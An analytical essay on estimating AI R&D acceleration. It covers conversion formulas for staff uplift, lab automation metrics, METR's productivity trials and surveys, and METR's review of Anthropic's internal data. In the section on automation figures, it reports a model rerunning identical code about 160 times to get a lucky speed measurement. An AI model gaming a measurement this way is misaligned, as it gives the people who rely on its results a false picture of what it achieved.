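AI also improves because companies train models with more compute, and faster staff don't directly change that. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs:

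overall progress multiplier = 2/3 × software progress multiplier + 1/3

With a labour acceleration of 4, this gives 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.76, which he rounds to 1.75. The fourfold gain therefore makes AI progress about 75% faster. With his own guess of 1.55 for labour acceleration, software improves 1.27 times as fast and AI as a whole about 1.18 times as fast. Benjamin Todd made a similar calculation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*. He put the gain in labour productivity at 1.6 and the overall gain at about 1.2, and wrote that the AI Futures team had told him their labour estimate was similar.

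Greenblatt isn't sure about the exponents. He considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, with the rest going to compute. The table applies his formula to all three values.

| Exponent on labour | Overall multiplier if labour is 1.55 times as fast | If labour is 4 times as fast | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
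| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

If the labour acceleration is 1.55, the exponent hardly matters, because every row gives an increase of between 9% and 24%. If it is 4, AI progress could be anywhere from a third faster to more than twice as fast, depending on the exponent. The exponent matters most for forecasting when the pace of AI progress will double, because the labour acceleration required ranges from under 4 to more than 20.

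The last column is also where Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree most. Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as a warning threshold, and estimated in the card that reaching it by making staff faster would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40. Under Greenblatt's formula, 5.3 would be enough, and he understands the figure in the AI Futures Project's model to be about 8. If we keep his two-thirds share for software and solve for the exponent, 8 corresponds to about 0.44 and 40 to about 0.25. So Anthropic appears to believe that researchers matter less, and compute more, than even the lowest exponent Greenblatt considers plausible would imply.

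But Anthropic may not have meant serial labour acceleration, since in the card it refers to uplift "on individual tasks". If a reported uplift of 4 corresponds to a serial labour acceleration of 1.55, a reported 40 might also correspond to something much smaller. Greenblatt accepts that this would explain the claim, and asked the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it privately. Until it does, nobody outside can tell whether Anthropic has good evidence that compute matters more or has only used a different unit. The difference matters to forecasters because in the first case even a large rise in uplift should cause little alarm.

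The formula has another weakness, which changing the exponents doesn't reveal. It has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so enough extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. As Whitfill and Wu found, the data can't rule out a value below 1. Suppose it is 0.5 and labour and compute keep the same weights, 0.55 and 0.45. The software progress multiplier, with compute unchanged, is then:

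1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45)

At a labour acceleration of 1.55, AI as a whole improves 1.16 times as fast, almost the same as in the previous case. At 4, it improves 1.47 times as fast instead of 1.76. However fast the staff become, the software multiplier can't exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2, so overall progress never exceeds 1.81 times its old pace. A lab could measure today's uplift perfectly and still not know which of the two cases applies. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, so it isn't suitable for forecasting progress after full automation, when labour could grow by far more.

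Greenblatt's estimate also describes the pace at one moment. Improvements get harder to find, which Greenblatt sets aside, so a lab whose staff became four times as fast and stayed there would not keep progressing at 1.75 times the old rate. Uplift has to keep rising for the acceleration to last.

### Checking claims with the formula

The conversion can also be run in reverse, to infer labour acceleration from an estimate of overall speed-up. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that coding models gave perhaps a "15-20% total factor speed up", compared with 5% six months earlier, according to a quotation in the LessWrong discussion. If he meant overall progress, Greenblatt's formula implies that labour accelerated by a factor of about 1.45 to 1.6. If he meant software progress alone, it implies 1.3 to 1.4. In the same month, Anthropic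 released Claude Opus 4.6, and 16 of its staff reported productivity gains with a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5. On either reading, Amodei's estimate is closer to Greenblatt's guess of 1.3 for the previous model, Opus 4.5, than to the staff survey.

This is only a weak reason to trust the lower numbers. Amodei was speaking loosely, and he could have expected the same gain in labour to produce less progress than Greenblatt does. With an exponent of 0.25, a labour acceleration of 2.5 would raise overall progress by 17%, which is within Amodei's range. So his statement would also fit if staff judged their own gains correctly and compute limits nearly everything at the company.

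Todd used similar reasoning to ask whether AI-assisted research produced Mythos. He estimated that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Under Greenblatt's formula, faster staff alone could triple the pace of progress only if AI accelerated labour by a factor of about 12. Nobody claims anything close to that for Opus 4.6, the best public model just before Mythos. Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute was a better explanation. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly, though it withheld the details as sensitive.

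The company added that any acceleration leading up to Mythos would reflect the help of earlier models, and so would not show that Mythos itself speeds up research. Greenblatt thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

### Why the labs' automation figures don't convert directly

Frontier companies also publish numbers that seem to track research automation more objectively than a survey does. Most of these numbers measure the fraction of work that AI does, which is the measure furthest from a speed.

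Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that reached production in May 2026. Favaro and Clark consider this figure conservative, because the company can't trace every line Claude writes and because other software generated some of the remaining code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The company also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

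If output per engineer is eight times the 2024 level and up to 20% of it isn't attributed to Claude, the unattributed part could be as much as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are surely not typing more than they did then, and one Anthropic employee said they had last written code about five months earlier. Much of the unattributed code must be machine-generated or Claude's own untraced work, so we can't infer from the 80% figure how much human effort is left.

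Even a perfect count of lines of code would not measure how much time people save. Anthropic has found that human review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. If a programmer used to spend two days writing a change and one day on review, and AI cuts the writing time to zero, the work goes three times as fast. If the change is also twice as long and review takes two days, the work goes only 1.5 times as fast, even though AI still writes all the code.

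In September 2026, Anthropic also published an R&D Automation Index, which gives the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% at the start of the series, which sources date variously to February or March. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). But the gain might be close to zero if Claude mostly leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started, and it could be larger if the work it leads had been holding up the rest. The rise in the index shows that Claude has taken on more responsibility, which helps in forecasting when full automation might arrive, but it doesn't measure how much research has sped up.

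In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the milestone of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that its agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this ratio describes how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, adds that the figure measures how long agents run, and that OpenAI's count of researchers includes people in support roles.

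If a day of agent work were as useful as a day of human work, 3.1 extra workdays would amount to a parallel labour acceleration of 4.1. An example from the Mythos card shows why agent work is usually less useful. An employee asked the model to make some code run faster. After it finished optimising, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. Those experiments would raise a count of agent hours or experiments without improving anything.

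OpenAI's success rates have a similar problem. More than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed a person to intervene, and the company's charts leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 50 out of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 30 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 71%, although the company could confirm success in only 50% of all tasks.

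A modeller can still use these indicators to see whether automation is spreading, as long as the company measures them consistently. To convert them into a speed, the modeller would also need to know what people do with the time they save and how long the remaining steps take. Greenblatt would prefer a third party to survey employees and managers who understand the different notions of uplift and are interested in forecasting, rather than an unbiased sample of staff. That would produce clearer answers, but people interested in forecasting AI may also share mistaken beliefs about it.

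### Easy gains and lasting acceleration

All the conversions so far assume that uplift applies to research in general. But AI might quickly find the improvements that are easy for it and then have little more to contribute until a better model arrives. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. The robot is cheap and quick, but it can reach only the lower part of the tree, while people can reach all of it.

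Let h be the share of the apples within the robot's reach, and let P and G be the effort that people and agents have put in. The share of apples still on the tree is then:

h × e^(−P−G) + (1 − h) × e^(−P)

People and agents both pick the low apples, but only people pick the high ones. Cunningham and Shetty let people and agents find apples at different rates, but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that one unit of effort by either finds about 63% of the remaining apples within reach, and that agents can reach 40% of the apples on a full tree.

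| Agent effort | Apples left | Human effort that would leave the same number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 62% | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 60% | 0.51 |

Cunningham and Shetty write that "two agents are not as good as two humans." The first unit of agent effort replaces 0.29 units of human effort, while the third replaces only 0.05. Even an unlimited number of agents would achieve less than twice as much as the first unit, though a company that looked only at that unit might expect ten times as many agents to achieve ten times as much.

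After the agents have found the easy improvements, people keep looking for the rest, and each unit of human effort still finds 63% of what is left. Progress therefore jumps once and then returns to its old pace, whereas in the usual models better AI makes research permanently faster. If staff report their uplift during the jump, a forecaster who puts that number into Greenblatt's formula will mistake a temporary speedup for a lasting one.

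The record of AI contributions up to spring 2026 fits this picture fairly well. Karpathy had an agent spend about two days improving the code that trains a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together reduced the training time by about 11%. He stressed that the gains were real and that he hadn't found them himself, but the changes were mostly adjustments to settings rather than new ideas. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, competitors have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. Two of the contributions made with AI saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, a new optimisation method from human researchers, saved 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

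Anthropic noticed the same pattern internally. In the first weeks of using Mythos, some employees claimed that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

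Other evidence suggests that agents can also find harder improvements. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models by 23%, though skilled engineers already had every reason to look for improvements there. In an Anthropic project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A problem with a clear score is also close to the easiest kind for agents to make progress on, even when the solution is clever.

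Cunningham and Shetty don't claim that AI progress will come in visible steps. Companies release new AI models every few months, and each one can reach further up the tree. People also use AI to speed up their own work, which the formal model ignores, and their discoveries create new low apples for agents to pick. If these effects are large enough, the jumps would merge into a smooth and faster trend. Progress could even become self-sustaining if there are enough apples just above the robot's current reach for each harvest to make the next robot tall enough for a larger harvest. The formal model also leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments, and the accompanying estimates are rough. In one place they value an agent's contribution to a well-studied problem at about a week of professional work, and in another at about a month.

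The model does point to a measurement that companies could make cheaply. After an agent has improved a piece of code, they could run the agent again on the improved version to see how much more it finds, then repeat this with each new AI model. If the second run finds almost nothing, most of the uplift from the first was a one-time gain. Anthropic's test of how much its models can speed up training code can't show this, because every model starts from the same unimproved code. Mythos's 52-fold speed-up measures how much it can improve code that nobody has optimized yet, and frontier researchers rarely work on such code.

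## How accurately people report their own speed-up

Someone who says that AI makes them four times as productive is comparing the month they just worked with an imagined month without AI. To test how accurate such comparisons are, researchers have to measure people's work with and without AI, then ask the same people how big they think the difference was. METR did this with software developers in early 2025. When it later tried to repeat the experiment, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

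### What developers believed in 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects averaging over a million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

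| Source | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Measured over 246 tasks | 19% more |

The machine learning experts included professionals from frontier labs. They had a detailed description of the study and could earn money for an accurate forecast, but they were further off than the developers.

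The developers were decent judges of their work in general. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. They could tell long tasks from short ones because they had done many of each, but they had never seen the same task done both with AI and without it.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort. Easier work may feel faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were trading speed for ease.

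The slowdown is out of date, since the models and tools have changed a great deal, but the error in the developers' beliefs may have persisted. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when they had worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. The sample was small, and the developers logged their own hours. Self-logging is a weakness, but it probably doesn't explain the result, because people who believe that AI saves them time would, if anything, log too few hours for the tasks they did with it.

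### The developers who went missing

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first (METR 2026). They submitted more than 800 tasks and used newer tools. AI reduced the time that returning developers needed by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These results look more favourable to AI than those of the first trial, but both intervals include no effect.

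METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the data. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, because it might have been randomly assigned to be done without AI.

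Even a few missing tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would shorten eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the experiment measures a reduction from 80 hours to 72, a saving of only 10%.

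Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that the data don't reliably show how large the speed-up is, and it is changing its methods.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. A forecaster who treats the speed figure as a gain in value would therefore overstate that gain by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, even if every respondent judged both perfectly.

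Some respondents to METR's survey appear to have overstated how much AI helped them. Seven claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could find public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about METR's first trial and corrected for overestimation. They might also have overcorrected, or done work that AI helps with less. The sample also has a selection problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

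Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at a median of 1.3 times. The first trial was under way then, and its participants believed they were getting a similar gain while AI was slowing them down. The survey respondents were different people and could have been right about themselves, but even a year later they thought AI had already been helping them.

People don't always give the highest estimate, however. In its study of Claude Code transcripts, METR also asked several of the staff how much faster AI had made their work over a few days. Each gave a lower number than a language model had calculated from their transcripts. The staff didn't necessarily underestimate their gains, because the model tended to exaggerate how long tasks would take by hand. Replacing self-reports with an automated estimate can therefore make the overstatement worse.

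### More code and slightly more software

Companies can count output instead of relying on self-reports. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, as measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses data on 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

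By the last month, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but that figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues also compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of AI use. Two other methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, but they average over the whole period since adoption, so they probably understate a gain that grows with practice. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so even the preferred figure could be too high or too low.

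The developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and working on more days each month explained at most a fifth of the gain. But people reviewed only 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and approved more of those without comment. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues couldn't measure what the extra code was worth.

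Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, came closer to measuring that. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
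|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

The same developer could truthfully report a gain of 180% in coding activity or 30% in finished software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased.

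They explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, suppose that coding and the later human work start with equal weights in a single stage of production. If coding becomes *a* times as fast and the human work doesn't change, output rises to this multiple of its old level:

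(0.5 × a^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Coding twice as fast raises output by 21%, four times as fast by 25%, and infinitely fast by only 26%. At such a company, whether programmers are right to report a speed-up of 2 or 4 times would hardly matter for output. Whether AI had started to do the reviewing would matter far more.

Code sometimes gets stuck because it passes its tests but isn't good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for a well-known coding benchmark. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI code that passed the automatic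 tests would not have been accepted.

Some of the rejected code failed to fix the problem or broke something else, and some was only poorly written. A developer who sees the tests pass and considers the task finished won't count the time needed to fix the code. But the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the AI had one attempt at each task and couldn't respond to the reviewer. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study is better evidence that benchmark scores shouldn't be read as productivity gains than it is of what AI can do now.

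### How much of this applies to a frontier lab

AI probably helps lab researchers more than it helped the developers in METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the slowdown came partly from the projects' size and the developers' familiarity with them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code started since 2022, but by only 12% in older code, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Research code is often new, and some of it has to work for only one experiment. Lab staff can also run many agents at once. In METR's transcript study, the person with the largest time savings averaged more than two main agents at a time, while the others usually had between one and 1.5.

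A large gain is also easier to notice than a small one. Developers who work at 0.84 times their usual speed with AI may well believe they are slightly faster. They seem less likely to misjudge whether AI speeds them up if it regularly finishes two weeks of their work in an afternoon.

Lab staff have to guess what they would have done without AI, and this gets harder as AI changes what they work on. METR's transcript study cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude was work that nobody would otherwise have done.

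A lab's production chain is also different, because its researchers are trying to make a better model and must run experiments that need scarce compute to get from code to that model. Demirer and colleagues' data leave out internal software, so their drop from 180% to 30% can't simply be applied to a lab. The drop could be larger if experiments are the main constraint, or smaller if agents can check results and decide what to run next, because they would then be doing some of the work that delays ordinary software.

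### Why a fixed discount doesn't work

METR's first trial doesn't show how to correct later self-reports, because it measured the error at only one level of believed speed-up. The developers believed that tasks took 80% of the usual time, but the tasks really took 119%. A forecaster could conclude that people overstate their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80), or that they understate the time by 39 percentage points. Both rules fit the trial, but they give different corrections for any self-report other than 80%.

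| Correction | If people report 2 times | If they report 4 times | If they report 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the speed by 1.49 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Add 39 points to the time | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The reported speed-up of 4 is roughly what Anthropic's staff said about Mythos Preview, and the 12 is what they told METR in autumn 2026. The second rule reduces the 4 to almost exactly Greenblatt's guess of 1.55, though this is a coincidence, and the first rule gives nearly twice that.

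The trial's own uncertainty widens the range further, because its confidence interval for the effect of AI ran from a 2% to a 39% increase in time taken. Applying both correction rules at both ends of that interval turns a reported fourfold speed-up into anything from 1.2 to 3.1 times. Under Greenblatt's formula for converting faster staff into faster AI progress, overall progress would be 7% to 58% faster, compared with 76% if the staff were right. These corrections account only for misjudged time, not for the difference between speed and value.

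METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that compared self-reported speed-up with experimental results for the same people on the same measure. Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, but most of the experiments tested older AI than the surveys covered, so some of the difference could come from real improvement in the AI.

The evidence therefore supports wider uncertainty and a central estimate below what people report, but not any particular discount. A modeller who starts from a survey result of 4 should run the model with values from slightly above 1 up to 4, putting most of the probability well below 4. Values near the top deserve some weight because METR's second trial probably missed the largest gains. Surveying more staff at the same lab wouldn't narrow this range much, because their errors are probably correlated.

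Even the trend in self-reports is less certain than it looks. If people always overstate their speed by the same factor, a reported rise from 2x to 4x still means the true gain has doubled. If they always overstate the time saved by 39 percentage points, the same rise means the true gain went from 1.12x to 1.56x, an increase of about 40%.

### Better measurements

Labs could remove some of the uncertainty by asking better questions. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. Its respondents predicted a gain of 2.5 times for March 2027, and comparing that with what they report that month would at least test whether their answers are consistent.

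Other measurements would depend much less on anyone's opinion. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, several of which bear directly on speed:

- **Compute efficiency** is how much less computing power a lab needs each year to reach the same level of performance.
- **Researcher time** is how staff divide their hours between activities, which software would record automatically.
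- **Compute distribution** is how much of a lab's computing power goes to each part of research, including running AI agents.
- **Capital share** is the percentage of research spending that goes to compute instead of people.

Compute efficiency is the closest of these to what a takeoff model needs. If a lab used to halve the compute it needed every year and now cuts it to a quarter, its software is improving twice as fast, whatever its staff believe about their productivity. But AI may not be the cause, since the lab might also have hired more researchers or bought more chips for experiments. Capital share is similarly ambiguous, because it rises when AI replaces researchers but also when a lab with the same researchers buys more chips.

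Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish the growth rate of their internal algorithmic efficiency and the share of research spending that goes to staff, data, experiments and running AI for research. These data are more useful together than separately, because a modeller with both could estimate how much of the faster progress came from larger inputs and how much could be due to AI. They also ask for direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances it produces.

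A lab would have to weight those advances by size. Suppose AI finds nine improvements that each raise efficiency by 1%, and a person finds one that raises it by 20%. AI has then produced 90% of the advances but only about a third of the total efficiency gain.

Labs may not want rivals to see these figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive figures only with auditors or governments, or that governments could publish totals for the whole industry. Either option would help public forecasters less than open data would, but more than another staff poll.

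Experiments are still needed. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks from the trial, but even more of them might refuse to join.

A lab could avoid refusals to work without AI by experimenting with new models instead of taking old ones away. It could give a new model to a random half of its research teams a month before the others, and compare what the two halves achieved. If three successive models each made teams 1.2 times as productive as the one before, together they would make teams about 1.7 times as productive. The lab could also ask the teams how much they thought each model had helped, and compare their answers with the measured gains, as METR did in 2025. But a month might be too short to capture the whole effect.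 At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers took about nine months of using AI to double their output.

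## METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic shared data with METR that included many of the figures modellers want labs to publish. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. With this data, outsiders with no stake in the company could compare insiders' claims with the company's own records.

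### What METR could see

METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including three that were better than any the company had released. METR's list of the other data, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, includes the history of algorithmic efficiency, the compute used in each kind of training, headcount, spending on AI agents, surveys of uplift by team, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances.

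METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, but the most sensitive ones were off limits. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considers the best informed at the company about measuring acceleration, met the team often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR could hardly have understood so much in 11 weeks without them, but it therefore relied on Anthropic for all of the internal data and some of the interpretation.

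McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions, according to ETV Bharat. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, but the company could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

### A steeper line

METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, but the staff still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence.

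The twofold figure is a judgement based on everything METR saw. The main published measurement behind it is the estimate of 1.9 from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had risen by ten points a year before that date, a ratio of 1.9 would mean they rose at a rate of 19 points a year afterwards.

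The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't account for every choice METR made in its analysis. METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out particular models. Almost every version still gave a figure around two, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Bot Mutiny gives the full range as 1.1 to 2.9.

The newest models strongly affect the estimate because there is only a year of data after October 2025. The three unreleased ones finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that the company had not released. Mowshowitz accepts that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos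 was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

Ord thinks a single jump could still explain much of the result. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. In the example above, an ordinary year's ten points plus a jump of nine would also give 19. After allowing for the jump, he estimates from the scores that progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before.

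If Mythos was a one-off jump, the models that came after it should improve at the old pace from a higher starting point. If research has sped up, they should keep improving at the faster pace. The unreleased models fit the second explanation better, but they cover only a few months, which is too short a period to rule out the first.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, rather than on the scores. This is a fair defence of METR, but it doesn't make the published measurement stronger. Readers who accept it are trusting METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

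The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Rodriguez reports that METR considers two explanations possible. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals and caught up, in which case its record exaggerates the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which could make the comparison misleading. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check this with public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result and says he came away convinced.

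### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute in 2026 than in 2025, but it had been adding compute in earlier years too. Steady growth in compute helps explain why the scores rise, but compute would have had to grow faster to explain why they began to rise more steeply.

A burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could also have started the acceleration. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 but that they can't explain why the faster pace has lasted. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain.

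Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. One published argument is that the scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR thinks other causes mattered most at that same time, which weakens the argument. Another argument comes from the interviews, where one researcher said that promising directions had emerged entirely because people "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." Staff also told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, with early signs of fully autonomous contributions.

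The 80% figure affects how much the report implies AI is speeding up researchers. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). Greenblatt's formula converts faster staff into faster AI progress, so running it in reverse shows how much AI must be accelerating labour. The table gives the results for METR's central estimate, both ends of its range, and the sceptical figure of 1.4.

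| New pace as a multiple of the old | Pace without AI | Speed-up due to AI | Labour acceleration this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 6.1 |

Cotra's estimate of the labour acceleration is higher, at roughly 4 to 9 times. She reasons that doubling overall progress through software alone would require software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this range to 2 to 3 because she isn't sure how much of the acceleration comes from AI. She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, which makes the labour acceleration the square of the software speed-up.

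Finally, she raises this to about 10, because months of faster progress have also used up the easy improvements faster. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. The table leaves this out, so its last column is probably too low if the acceleration has lasted as long as METR thinks.

Cotra notes that a labour acceleration of 10 is surprisingly close to the roughly 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported. But she also says the true figure could be much higher or lower, and METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's. The staff overstated the acceleration by a factor of 3.4 if it is really 3.5, but by a factor of only 1.2 if it is 10. Modellers therefore can't use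 METR's measurement to decide how much to discount self-reports until there is better evidence on how labour converts into progress.

The polls may still be useful for measuring the trend. According to The Indian Express, the 12-fold gain was double what staff had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. If people exaggerate by a similar factor each time, AI's help to researchers grew quickly over the summer.

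### What the redactions hide

The redactions cover most of METR's best evidence, including its analysis of bottlenecks and much of its argument that AI is causing the acceleration. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

The hidden evidence may not be decisive. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make, and Rodriguez writes that the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold estimate more seriously. Readers still can't tell whether another investigator would have drawn the same conclusion from the evidence.

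McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the dangers that concern METR. This is a good reason to withhold some details. But withholding them means readers can examine the pace of progress more easily than its cause or the obstacles ahead, which matter more for forecasting takeoff.

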